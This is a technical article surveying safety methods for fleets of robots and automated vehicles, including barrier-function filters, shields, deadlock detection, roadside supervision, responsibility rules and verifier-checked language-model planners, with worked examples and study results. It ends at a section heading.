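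A central computer doesn't have to check every pair of robots, because robots that are far apart can't collide soon. The robots can also do the remaining work themselves. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) splits each pair's safety condition in half, so that each robot can do its share without negotiating. At 4 metres in the example, each robot would brake at about 1.3 m/s². This is stricter than a joint decision, because a robot with an urgent job can't leave all the braking to the other one.

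In this design, every robot has its own advanced controller, baseline controller and decision module. The module switches to the baseline controller if the worst possible actions could bring *h* below zero within one time step. The baseline controller then raises *h* as fast as it can. The module switches back only when *h* is high enough that it could not fall below zero for several time steps, which prevents the robot from switching rapidly between the two controllers.

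Mehmood and colleagues simulated 15 robots flocking like birds, with simple rules for staying close, matching speed and not crowding. Under those rules alone, robots repeatedly came too close to each other until the flock settled after about 40 seconds. With the safety system added, they never came too close, and the flock settled after about 18 seconds. The safety system's baseline controller steered the robots for an average of only 2.5 per cent of the time. The comparison used one run with the system and one without, from the same starting positions, so the faster settling may not be typical. In another simulation, four ground rovers using the system kept a safe distance while driving through a series of points on collision courses. The safety guarantee requires every robot to run the system and to sense its neighbours' positions and speeds accurately.

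Barrier functions have also worked on real machines, although the teams were small. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt deliberately gave wheeled robots controllers that would make them collide, and with the filter on, all of them reached their goals safely. In *Safe Certificate-Based Maneuvers for Teams of Quadrotors Using Differential Flatness* (2017), the same researchers used the method on five four-rotor drones. The Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers can run their own programs on real robots over the internet, passes every user's commands through such a filter. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016) describes four robots swapping positions this way. A filter suits a shared laboratory because it protects the robots without anyone having to understand each visitor's program.

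The basic filter can fail when a robot has neighbours on several sides. Avoiding one may mean moving towards another, and there may be no command that satisfies every condition. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) lists this among the method's open problems. The 2017 paper on wheeled robots solves it by adding an emergency braking manoeuvre, and proves that the manoeuvre is always possible if the robots were safe to begin with. The robots then avoid a collision but may end up stopped in a crowd.

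### Shields for several machines

A barrier function suits rules about distance, but many other rules concern separate choices, such as which drone may enter a row of shelves or use the charger. A shield is a program that can enforce such rules by replacing unsafe actions before the machines carry them out, while leaving safe actions unchanged. Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor only forbids actions, whereas a shield also picks the substitute, such as hovering instead of flying to the charger.

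In *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems*, Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues (2019) build a shield by solving a game between the shield and its environment. In each turn, the environment chooses the circumstances and the actions that the machines propose, which may be unsafe. The shield then chooses the actions that the machines carry out. The environment wins if the machines ever break a rule. Before the machines start work, a computer removes every state from which the environment could force a violation, working backwards as in the corridor example with braking distances. In each remaining state, the shield has at least one safe reply, and it leaves the proposed actions unchanged if they lead to another remaining state.

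Going all the way back matters because programs that look only one step ahead can cause deadlocks, as Bharadwaj and colleagues point out. Such a program might let two drones enter a narrow row from opposite ends, since every step is safe until they meet. The full calculation doesn't automatically prevent this, because two hovering drones don't violate a rule against collisions. But the researchers' warehouse example also forbids drones from running out of power away from the charger. A permanent standoff would eventually break that rule, so the calculation would exclude it.

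If two drones are heading for the same charger, stopping either one would work, so the designer has to specify which correction is better. Bharadwaj and colleagues assign each correction a penalty. The penalty can be the same for any intervention, increase with the number of machines affected, or be higher for a machine with important work. The shield then minimises the worst total penalty it could incur before returning control. In the warehouse simulation, the researchers gave one of three drones a higher penalty, so the shield corrected the other two where possible.

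Working out that worst case requires an assumption about how many bad actions the machines might propose in a row, so Bharadwaj and colleagues set a maximum. The drones stay safe even if they exceed it, but the shield may then never return control. This can also cause deadlock, since two drones that keep trying to enter each other's space will exceed any limit. A higher limit makes the shield more robust but harder to compute. For the three drones, raising it from two to five increased the game from 41,544 states to about 750,000. Finding the optimal corrections then took about 2 hours 45 minutes instead of 50 minutes, on top of an hour for the basic shield.

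Always correcting the machine that is least disruptive to correct could make one drone do all the waiting. A fair shield must not correct the same drone every time if correcting a different one would have worked. The formal definition is weak because it concerns endless runs. A shield that corrected one drone a thousand times, spared it once and repeated this pattern forever would count as fair. An operator who cares about delivery times would need a limit on consecutive corrections.

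The main obstacle to designing a central shield in advance is the size of the game that must be solved. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019) reports that the design problem became intractable beyond four agents on a 5 by 5 grid. For 20 agents on a 50 by 50 grid, the game would have more than 10¹⁰⁰ states.

Their alternative puts a small enforcer on each robot and computes a correction only when a conflict is coming. Nearby robots share the next few steps of their intended paths. If two paths conflict, the robot with the lowest priority searches for a detour around the others. If a conflict remains, the robot with the next-lowest priority does the same. Each search treats the other robots' paths as fixed, so it covers only a few hundred combinations of place and time. This resembles the prioritised planning that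 warehouses use, but the robots do it themselves as they travel.

Fixed priorities could make the lowest-ranked robot give way forever. Raju and colleagues therefore move a robot to the bottom of the order when it reaches its goal, so every robot eventually gets to the top, where nothing can change its path. If a robot has no way around the others, the enforcers can open a gap by shifting each robot in a line by one place. In one simulation, a robot escaped this way from the middle of a 3 by 3 block of robots. The proof that every robot makes progress allows for very long delays, up to 25,000 steps for 50 robots that look ten steps ahead.

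With 50 robots on the 50 by 50 grid, resolving a conflict took 1.67 seconds at best. If all 50 robots interfered with one another, the total was 83.5 seconds. If a collision is ten steps away, the robots can avoid it in that case only if each step lasts more than eight seconds or they stop while they compute. Raju and colleagues ran the test in Python on an ordinary laptop, so better software could be much faster.

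The method assumes that neighbouring robots share their real intentions and follow the same priority rules. Robots must also be able to wait where they are, and there must be another route when any single link between two cells is blocked. A warehouse with dead-end aisles doesn't meet the last condition.

### When the safety filter causes the deadlock

If the filter works, the two robots in the braking example will stop 1 metre apart, but they may then stay there. Each robot's own controller keeps commanding it to drive forward, towards a goal behind the other robot, and the filter has to cancel that command. Steering to one side would get the robots past each other, but it would change their commands more than cancelling them does, so a filter that makes the smallest possible change holds both robots still.

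*Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) analyses this case and finds that robots can remain stuck short of their goals until something intervenes. A small nudge can free them, but they may get stuck again. If the nudges are random, for example, both robots may move towards the same wall and meet there. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt added a program that detects a deadlock and then moves the robots in a consistent direction, such as each robot's own right, so that they pass each other. They took this idea from traffic rules.

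It may be better to remove the symmetry before anyone has to stop. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, do this for robots whose straight corridors cross at one point. Their barrier function allows at most one robot's centre in a zone around the crossing, and the zone grows with the robots' stopping distance. They also add a term to the optimisation that says which robot should yield. For two robots, that term is

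(*q*₁₂ + *q*₂₁)*u*₁*u*₂ + *u*ₘ(*q*₁₂ − *q*₂₁)(*u*₁ − *u*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the robots' accelerations, *u*ₘ is the strongest braking (a negative number), and the designer chooses *q*₁₂ and *q*₂₁. If *q*₁₂ is smaller, robot 1 yields. Suppose both robots' own controllers command 1 m/s², the strongest braking is −2 m/s², *q*₁₂ is 0 and *q*₂₁ is 0.2. If the optimisation gives equal weight to following the controllers and to yielding, robot 1 accelerates at about 0.7 m/s² and robot 2 at about 1.1 m/s². The robots therefore start to separate in time while they are still far from the crossing, where a small difference in speed is enough. An ordinary filter would leave both commands alone at that distance.

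Rostomyan and colleagues prove that with suitable settings, any number of robots can share the crossing without deadlock. The settings only give a preferred order, whereas the dependency graphs that many warehouses use fix the order. A robot that should yield can therefore still go first if the other is late. In simulations, the robots followed these preferences and kept coordinating when some robots failed.

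The guarantee requires extra space. The controller may fall slightly short of the barrier condition so that the optimisation always has a solution, and a larger safety margin has to make up for this. A heavier penalty reduces the shortfall only up to a point, because the robots can brake only so hard. The proof also assumes that the robots are identical and that a central computer knows all their positions and speeds.

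## Can vehicles from different companies be supervised together?

Robotaxis from competing companies run different software, and no central computer tracks all their positions or planned movements. Some driving systems have separate programs for perception, prediction and planning, while others use one neural network to turn sensor data directly into a path. The companies keep these details private, so a supervisor has to treat each car as a black box. The cars also share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, whom a supervisor can observe but not command.

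Developers have mostly prepared robotaxis for human traffic. Herger points out that cars that learned to cope with erratic people are now meeting other robotaxis, which behave erratically in different ways from people.

### Finding deadlocks from the outside

*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for traffic situations in which automated cars deadlock. It has no access to the cars' plans, so it infers from their motion which car is waiting for which. It draws an arrow from car A to car B in the wait-for graph if A has been practically stationary (below 0.01 m/s) for about five seconds and the path A seemed to be following just before it stopped conflicts with B's predicted path. It needs the path from before the stop because a stationary car's current motion doesn't show where it is heading.

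Deadlocks are rare in randomly generated traffic, so the program steers its search towards them. It starts with a scenario of up to about six automated cars, each with a starting point, a destination and a departure time, and runs it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. If no deadlock occurs, it scores how close the scenario came to one. Half of the score depends on how often the cars' paths cross. The other half uses the lowest value, over all crossing points and pairs of cars, of

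|*t*₁ − *t*₂| + *v*₁ + *v*₂,

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the times at which the two cars reach the crossing point and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are their speeds there. A low value means that two slow cars arrived almost together.

The program then changes the scenario and tries again. If one car reached a crossing four seconds before another, the program makes the first car leave two seconds later and the second leave two seconds earlier. It also adds cars whose routes cross more of the existing routes. It keeps the variants that score better and changes them further.

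Cheng and colleagues tested two research driving systems, Roach and OpenCDA, at a junction, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. Roach is a neural network that learned to drive by trial and error. OpenCDA follows rules for cooperation, and its cars can exchange messages. The simulator gave both systems exact information about their surroundings, so none of the deadlocks came from poor perception. For comparison, the researchers generated scenarios at random and with DoppelTest, an earlier tool designed mainly to find safety violations. They averaged the results of five two-hour runs, each long enough for about 100 scenarios, and watched the recordings to check which detected deadlocks were real.

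| Search method | Roach: detected | Roach: confirmed | OpenCDA: detected | OpenCDA: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 | 5.4 | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 | 122.8 | 48.2 |

STCLocker detected 188.2 deadlock scenarios across the two systems, 3.2 times as many as the 58.8 detected by DoppelTest, the better of the two alternatives. For confirmed deadlocks alone, the ratio is 2.8. Cheng and colleagues report an average ratio of 3.39 without explaining how they calculated it. They may have used a method similar to averaging the separate ratios for the four road layouts, which gives 3.36.

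About half of the detected deadlocks were false alarms, but the method still did better than a simple timer that reports any car stationary for too long. The researchers counted 68 per cent of its detections as real deadlocks for Roach and 40 per cent for OpenCDA, compared with 46 and 20 per cent for the timer. During testing, a false alarm takes somebody a few minutes to check on video, but a live supervisor with the same error rate would often give orders to cars that were about to move anyway.

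Cars that could communicate still deadlocked. In one motorway merge, an OpenCDA car slowed down to join a platoon behind another car, while that car slowed down to avoid it, and both got stuck. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Roach cooperates better, because STCLocker detected only about half as many deadlocks with it. They suggest that OpenCDA's rules are too sensitive to the order in which cars make decisions. The numbers of confirmed deadlocks from STCLocker are almost equal for the two systems, which weakens their argument. But in the random scenarios, which are a better guide to ordinary traffic, OpenCDA had four times as many confirmed deadlocks as Roach. The two systems differ in much more than communication, so these results don't show that exchanging messages makes deadlock more likely.

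### A supervisor beside the road

Wang and colleagues designed COSAFE for cases like the unmarked junction. It supervises cars from a roadside unit, a fixed station that has its own sensors and exchanges data with nearby vehicles. Each participating car keeps its own driving software. Several times a second, the car uploads its position, heading, speed and planned path, and its next target point and manoeuvre. It also uploads an encoded top-down view of what its sensors detect.

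The roadside unit converts these views to its own coordinates and merges them with the view from its own sensors. If a lorry hides a cyclist from the unit, a car on the other side can still detect the cyclist. The software then estimates where everyone will be over the next three seconds. It matches each participating car to an object in the merged view and uses the plan that car uploaded. For everyone else, it relies on predictions.

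It then checks every participating car for four hazards:

- **Collision:** the car's outline, with a safety margin around it, will overlap another road user's within three seconds.
- **Stop signal:** the car will enter the area of a red light or stop sign without coming to a halt.
- **Deadlock:** the car is part of a closed loop in the wait-for graph. As in STCLocker, a stationary car's arrows depend on the path it was following before it stopped.
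- **Stalling:** the car is stationary for no legitimate reason and isn't waiting for anyone.

A car that fails a check stays flagged for a short time afterwards, so that noisy predictions don't switch the supervision on and off.

The software then chooses new paths for all the flagged cars together. For each car, it takes a library of typical manoeuvres, such as turning or changing lane, adapts them to the scene and adds plain braking as a last resort. It discards any manoeuvre that would leave the road or hit anything it does not control, including the cars it has judged safe. It gives each remaining option a penalty, which is lower if the car stays close to its intended route and far from other traffic.

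The software then looks for the combination of non-conflicting paths with the lowest total penalty. Three cars with six options each have 216 combinations, but a technique called branch and bound lets the software skip many of them. If the best complete combination so far has a penalty of 1.5, and the options chosen for the first two cars already total 1.6, the software skips every option for the third.

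When two cars' paths cross, the software gives priority to the car that would arrive first and stores that decision for later steps. Otherwise it might switch priority from one car to the other, and neither would get through.

Finally, a small program in each car carries out the decision. If the roadside unit sends a path, the car follows it; otherwise, the car follows its own plan. The SAE's J3216 standard calls this prescriptive cooperation, though here it applies only to flagged cars.

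If no combination works, all the flagged cars brake. Braking always remains an option, even if a car would hit something while braking, so the software can always select a response, but that response may be unsafe. COSAFE therefore has no equivalent of the safety proofs behind barrier functions. Wang and colleagues say only that it aims to keep the scene free of the four hazards if its perception and predictions are accurate and the cars follow their paths closely.

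### How COSAFE performed in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested COSAFE with seven driving systems on InterDrive, a set of 46 simulated routes on which two to eight automated cars have overlapping paths among other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. In the main test, all the automated cars on a route ran the same driving system. The driving score is the share of the route the cars completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that falls with every violation.

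COSAFE raised driving scores by 70.03 per cent on average. Because this figure averages percentage gains, the systems that scored worst without supervision have the most influence on it. VAD's score rose by 165 per cent from a very low base, while the system that scored best without supervision gained only 14 per cent. The average score rose from 56 to 86 out of 100.

Total violations fell by 87.80 per cent, from 492 to 60. Deadlocks fell by less than collisions, from 56 to 18. Two of the seven systems, VAD and UniAD, caused 275 of the 371 collisions that occurred without supervision, so much of the improvement came from correcting poor driving. Commercial robotaxis crash far less often than these research systems do on InterDrive, so a supervisor has less to correct.

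The most informative comparison is with ARGUS, a safety program that takes over each car separately. It works with three of the seven driving systems, and their combined results were as follows:

| Safety program | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 296 | 14 |
| ARGUS, one car at a time | 61 | 40 |
| COSAFE, all cars together | 20 | 8 |

ARGUS prevented most collisions but nearly tripled the deadlocks, because cars that braked independently ended up waiting for one another. This is good evidence that individually safe cars can block each other, although it comes from a simulator.

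COSAFE sometimes has the same side effect. With VAD, deadlocks rose from one to five because the cars were often too close together for any forward path to work, so the software stopped them all. COSAFE can't make a car reverse, which would be a serious limitation in head-on standoffs like those in Austin.

The hazard checks had a precision of 0.836, so about one intervention in six was unnecessary. Their recall was 0.943, meaning they missed about 6 per cent of violations. Wang and colleagues combine the two figures into an F3 score of 0.930, a standard measure that gives much more weight to recall. That weighting is reasonable for safety, but it obscures the unnecessary interventions, which companies would care about because each one overrides a car that was driving properly.

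To find out which parts of COSAFE matter, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time, using a driving system called TCP:

| Version | Driving score | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP without COSAFE | 71.35 | 21 | 4 |
| Complete COSAFE | 92.42 | 2 | 1 |
| No shared data from the cars | 78.42 | 14 | 5 |
| No deadlock or stalling check | 84.28 | 2 | 9 |
| Best path for each car separately | 57.25 | 82 | 1 |
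| Priority by order of arrival | 82.96 | 18 | 2 |
| Random braking when paths conflict | 71.78 | 26 | 8 |

Choosing each car's path separately was much worse than having no supervisor. The software had the same complete view as before, but it sent cars onto paths that crossed. A supervisor with good information can still cause collisions if it doesn't coordinate its own commands.

In the test closest to a street with several companies' vehicles, the cars on each route ran three different driving systems in rotation, and COSAFE had no information about which car ran which. Collisions fell from 51 to 9, deadlocks from 6 to 2 and stalls from 18 to 6. The share of routes completed without any violation rose from 30 to 52 per cent, so almost half of the routes still had at least one violation.

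The roadside calculations took about 80 milliseconds per step, less than half the time that the fastest driving system needed for its own planning. A half-second communication delay did more harm, lowering TCP's driving score from 92.42 to 83.05 and raising the number of collisions from two to six. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time, so the new path it receives is already out of date. Losing 30 per cent of the messages mattered less, with a score of 90.27, because the next message usually came soon afterwards. The tests delayed or dropped only messages from the roadside unit to the cars. Delays in the cars' uploads would also make the unit's view of the scene out of date.

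Real companies would have to agree on a common format for the top-down views. This problem didn't arise in the experiment because all seven systems used the same program to produce the views. COSAFE also doesn't handle broken sensors or brakes, and it requires every participating company to let an outside computer steer its cars.

### Common rules instead of a supervisor

It would be much simpler if every car followed the same rules and nobody had to supervise them. The best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving technology company Mobileye published in 2017. It turns common-sense duties, such as not hitting the car in front, into formulas. The minimum distance behind another car is

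*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* that of the front car. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at *B*. The rear car takes a time *ρ* to respond and may accelerate at up to *a* in the meantime, after which it brakes at *b* or harder. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance that the front car covers while stopping.

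Suppose both cars are driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the response time is half a second, *a* is 3 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The rear car needs 41.9 metres to stop and the front car 14.1, so the gap must be at least 27.8 metres.

RSS has similar rules for cars travelling side by side and at junctions, where a car with right of way must still brake if somebody else takes it. A car that breaks a rule is to blame for the resulting crash. If every car follows the rules, and the assumptions about braking and response times hold, no crash should happen. A car can apply the rules using only its own sensors. The rules also work around human drivers, and a company can adopt them without revealing anything to its competitors.

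But avoiding blame doesn't prevent deadlock. When two cars are waiting at an unmarked junction, neither is too close to the other or has taken the other's right of way, and without a crash there is nobody to blame. RSS determines when a car must brake, but in ordinary traffic it doesn't require a stationary car to set off. Setting off first carries a small risk of being at fault and waiting carries none, so a company that cared only about blame would have its cars wait.

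An extra rule can settle the simplest cases. In countries where drivers give way to traffic from the right, the car from the west would wait for the car from the south. But if cars arrive from all four directions at once, each has to give way to the one on its right, and the wait-for graph is a loop of four. Human drivers resolve this when one of them waves another through.

When tested, the simple rule of giving priority by order of arrival halved TCP's deadlocks but left 18 of the 21 collisions. A roadside unit worked out the order and found the paths in that test, so cars that each applied the rule alone could do worse, for instance if two of them predicted different orders of arrival.

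### Letting the cars negotiate

Cars could also settle who goes first by exchanging proposals. CoLMDriver, one of the seven systems in the COSAFE experiment, does this with language models. Without a supervisor, it had the highest driving score of the seven, 79.83, but its cars had 18 collisions and 7 deadlocks over the 46 routes. COSAFE reduced these to 6 collisions and 1 deadlock. Another system, CoDriving, shares what the cars perceive but doesn't negotiate, and it had 40 collisions and 4 deadlocks. Shared perception helps a car notice a conflict, but the cars still have to decide who goes first.

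CoLMDriver took an average of 4.8 seconds for each planning step. A car at 50 km/h travels about 67 metres in that time, so this is far too slow to prevent a collision, though it would be fast enough for two cars that have already stopped. Negotiation may therefore be more useful for ending standoffs than for avoiding crashes, and cars that negotiate this slowly would still need something like RSS or COSAFE while moving.

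Competing companies would also need a way to settle disagreements. If both programmed their cars to insist on going first, the negotiation would deadlock too. A random draw would solve this, provided neither company could rig it.

### What robotaxi companies share

No robotaxi company appears to have announced that its cars exchange live positions or plans with a competitor's. 快科技 states that the cars in Austin can't communicate across brands. This is plausible but poorly documented, because 快科技 cites no company.

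Companies are reluctant to share even old data. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 employees of autonomous vehicle companies who work with records of crashes and near misses. They found that companies rarely share more than the law requires. Preparing the data takes a lot of work, and sharing it can reveal how a company's machine-learning models and infrastructure operate. The employees also regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. *Why companies don’t share AV crash data* (Kelley, 2025) quotes Sandhaus as saying, "There's really not a lot of shared knowledge between these companies."

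The interviews were about crash records, not live coordination, but COSAFE's uploads would probably meet the same resistance, because a top-down view of what a car detects also shows what it misses. The version of COSAFE that received no data from the cars had 14 collisions, compared with 2 for the complete system, which gives a rough idea of how secrecy would affect safety. Cars in that version still had to follow the roadside unit's instructions.

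Sharing tests might be easier than sharing data. The Cornell team that did the interviews suggests "exam questions" that every company's cars would have to pass, and a virtual city in which a federal agency could test them. STCLocker could supply some of the questions. However, a deadlock can depend on how two companies' cars react to each other, so testing each company's cars separately could miss it. The agency would have to run both companies' software on the same virtual street.

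Most current efforts concern communication between companies and public authorities. *Data for Autonomous Transportation Awareness* (2026), a report from a US national laboratory, covers what robotaxi services and cities need to tell each other about hazards, roadworks, kerb rules and the services' performance. Fischer's *Green Lights and Red Flags* (2026) describes proposed US legislation that would require operators to set up coordination protocols and emergency hotlines. The proposal followed warnings from regulators that driverless vehicles had interfered with emergency operations. Cities don't yet have good access to company data. ARC/Center for Urban Research's *Autonomous Vehicle Symposium Summary* (2026) attributes the difficulty of comparing crash records to fragmented reporting rules and operators' control of the data.

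Competing drone companies around Dallas already exchange flight plans. Doing the same for moving cars would be harder, because the drone companies reserve airspace before take-off, while a car may revise its path several times a second. Stopped cars are an easier case, because two cars would need to exchange only their positions, their intended directions and whether each has room to reverse to end a standoff. Bystanders can see most of that from the pavement, so sharing it would reveal very little about either company's software.

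## What changes when language models plan for several robots?

CoLMDriver uses language models to settle which vehicle goes first, but a language model can also plan the work of a whole team. It takes an instruction in ordinary words, splits it into tasks, assigns each task to a robot and sometimes proposes the routes. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes one such planner, which assigns roles to a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a four-rotor drone according to what each can do. Conventional path planners can't divide up the work like this, because they need each robot's destination before they start.

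Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues built a system of this kind for 20 simulated robots (*Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, 2026). An operator types a command such as "Move cargo from Security to Admin". The language model turns it into a plan that can use four kinds of action: moving robots to goals, forming a group, disbanding it, and doing nothing. A conventional program then works out the routes.

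Leaving routes to a conventional program is sensible. *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Models has not Succeeded* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2024) found that language models could route several robots through an empty room but failed on maps with rooms and mazes. Models have improved a lot since then, but they still make mistakes when several things move at once. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on puzzles that involved laying railway track so that several cars, all moving at the same time, reached an engine in the right order without colliding. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 30.5 per cent of 200 hard puzzles at the first attempt and 59.5 per cent within five attempts. Interactions between cars caused 59 per cent of its first-attempt failures.

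Predicting what a plan will do was much easier than making one. On an easier set of puzzles, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra correctly predicted how a working layout would run in 91.3 per cent of cases, but only 22.8 per cent of its own first layouts worked. The models had to answer without running any code. A conventional search program solved 992 of 1,000 puzzles in the wider collection within ten minutes each, so a model that could write and run such a program would probably do much better.

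Language models also make mistakes in assigning work. In three of Tuzov and colleagues' 13 runs planned by a language model, the saved plan sent an extra robot to a pickup that already had one. Each assignment was valid by itself, so a check on the plan's format accepted both. Those three runs still completed their tasks. In two further runs, a separate rule against double assignments removed the extra robot. Two models planning separately can also produce sensible plans that conflict, because neither has the other's plan.

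### A shared check on separate plans

The usual remedy is to test the plan with ordinary software and return any errors to the model. Most of the high-performing systems in *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a survey, correct their plans in this or a similar way. Khatana, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning*, apply it to robots that each have their own language model. Each model proposes an order of places to visit, and a conventional planner turns that into a path with times. A verifier shared by all the robots then checks that every pair satisfies

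‖*x*₁(*t*) − *x*₂(*t*)‖ ≥ *d*

at every time *t*, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the robots' planned positions and *d* is the required separation.

Suppose two cars approach a crossing at right angles, both at 10 m/s, and one would reach it half a second after the other. They would come within about 3.5 metres of each other, midway between the two arrival times. If *d* is 7 metres, the plan fails. The verifier sends one car's model the identity of the other car, the time and place of the conflict, and how close the cars would get. The other car keeps its plan, so the model has to find a new plan in which its own car reaches the crossing about a second after the other or avoids the crossing. The verifier then checks again.

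Conflict-based search also replans one robot at a time, but it keeps track of the alternatives, so it can go back to them. In Khatana and colleagues' method, the language model can respond with any change, including one that causes a new conflict elsewhere. They don't prove that the exchange will end.

Tests of the method used two cars in the CARLA driving simulator. Each car had to visit two, five or nine places and return to its start, and a trial failed if the cars ever came within 7 metres of each other. The tests compared using a separate language model for each car with using a single model to plan for both. The single planner was faster when there were few places to visit, but the gap narrowed as the number grew. The times for separate planners are averages over the two models, so they understate the total computing. Avoiding collisions became harder with more places to visit, although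 the paper doesn't report how many trials succeeded.

The model's routes also depended on how the researchers described the map. When they gave it a list of which points connect to which, its routes consistently followed the roads. Raw coordinates sometimes led to shorter routes, but also to routes that included points off the map.

### Checking everywhere a robot could go

A robot may be slightly ahead of, behind or to one side of its planned position. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026) therefore check the whole region where each robot could be. They coordinate a four-legged robot that has a camera and a small car that doesn't. A central server uses one model to describe the camera's view and another to propose an action, such as "proceed", "replan" or "stop", but neither model can set a speed or steer.

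For each robot, the server computes a region *R* that contains every position it could reach in the next 1.5 seconds, allowing for disturbances. It then applies three tests:

- **Obstacles:** *R* ∩ *O* = ∅. The region must not touch *O*, the obstacles together with a margin around them. The margin allows for the robot's size, errors in its estimated position, errors in the camera's view, and delay.
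- **Safe corridor:** *R* ⊆ *C*. The whole region must lie inside *C*, the floor that the server has classified as safe to drive on.
- **Overlap between robots:** *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ = ∅. The two robots' regions must not touch.

If all three tests pass, the server approves the motion. If only the corridor test fails, it holds the robot and requests a new plan. The server stops any robot that might hit an obstacle or the other robot.

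Suppose two robots face each other 2.5 metres apart and each could travel up to 1.5 metres in the 1.5 seconds covered. Their regions overlap, so the server stops them. If they were 4 metres apart, it would let them continue. The overlap test is stricter than Khatana and colleagues' distance test because it ignores when each robot would be at a given spot during those 1.5 seconds. It would reject a plan in which one robot crosses a spot just after the other has left.

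At a descending staircase, the obstacle test passed in all 361 decisions because there was nothing to hit, but the corridor test rejected every one. The server approved motion in 56.4 per cent of decisions in an office with a clear path, 47.7 per cent in a corridor that a pedestrian entered, and 37.9 per cent when the robot followed a person at close range.

None of the four scenes was designed to test overlap between the robots, the most important test for interference. Dwedar and colleagues list overlap as one of the reasons for rejections but don't say how often it occurred. They also defined a version without the reachability check, which would have shown how many unsafe commands the check prevents, but did not run it.

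The main facts about the two evaluations are as follows:

| | Khatana and colleagues | Dwedar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Two simulated cars; two simulated drones; one real drone | One real four-legged robot and one real car |
| Environment | Road network in CARLA; drone tests with obstacles | Indoor laboratory |
| Amount of testing | Number of trials not reported | 1,953 decisions in 65.1 seconds |
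| Baseline | One model planning for both cars | None tested |
| Success rate | Not reported | Not reported; 39.8% of decisions approved motion |
| Collisions | Not reported | Not reported |
| Delay | Planning times shown only in charts | About 1.2 seconds, an estimate |

The 1,953 decisions provide less evidence than they appear to, because most of them probably relied on an earlier description of the scene. Running both models took 1.2 seconds, so the server could do this only about 54 times in 65 seconds if it ran them one after another. Delay could also weaken the check, because the robots could accept commands up to 2 seconds old when a person was present, but the server had predicted only 1.5 seconds ahead. The allowance for delay in the obstacle margin may cover some of that gap.

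### One planner or several?

A single planner can consider the whole team, but it has more to keep track of as the team grows. Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, compared four arrangements on simulated warehouse-style tasks with up to 32 robots. A central model did well with a few robots and much worse with many. Separate models that had to agree through discussion did worst, often repeating each other or proposing the same action again. The best arrangement was a hybrid in which a central model assigned actions and each robot's own model could object. According to the survey mentioned above, the hybrid succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time on one box-moving task, compared with 25 per cent for discussion alone.

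Those experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and a discussion that became too long for the model counted as a failure. Current models can handle much longer discussions, so separate planners may now do better. *DynaHMRC* (2026) reports that its separate planners did better overall than a central one on long tasks with several goals. It explains that a central planner has to work from a compressed summary of the whole team's situation, while each robot's own planner can use that robot's observations and memory directly.

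The most informative comparison comes from Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, who ran 900 episodes of a simulated game. Four defenders had 40 seconds to keep two or four intruders out of a region. In one version, a central model gave all the orders. In another, each defender had its own model and the defenders bid for tasks in an auction. The third version used the same separate models and bids but no auction. Leaving out episodes in which one defender sent false reports, the results were:

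| Arrangement | Episodes in which an intruder got through |
|---|---|
| Separate models with an auction | 15% |
| Separate models without an auction | 29% |
| One central model | 32% |

On a perfect network, the auction prevented all duplicated work, whereas without it at least two defenders were doing the same task in 68 per cent of checks. The central model almost never duplicated tasks either, but it rarely sent anyone to look for undetected intruders. It also depended more on communication. Shortening the defenders' radio range raised the central team's failure rate by 18 percentage points but hardly changed the auction team's.

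These results support using an auction more than they support using separate language models. In the auction team, a fixed formula did most of the scoring, and each model could only choose among preset adjustments. The failure rate rose from 15 to 53 per cent when the same cheap model set the formula's weights. A stronger model reduced the central planner's failures on a perfect network from 15 to 8 in 60 episodes. A barrier filter prevented accidental collisions between defenders, so avoiding them did not depend on the models being right.

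The game paused while the models were thinking, which hid another cost. A call took a median of 2.0 seconds with the cheap model and 5.7 seconds with the stronger one. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation*, give a simple condition for when central planning saves time:

*t*_upload + *t*_planning + *t*_download < *t*_wait,

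where *t*_wait is how long a robot would otherwise expect to wait because its path overlaps another's. A planner that needs 5.7 seconds isn't worth consulting about a three-second delay at a crossing.

### Permissions outside the model

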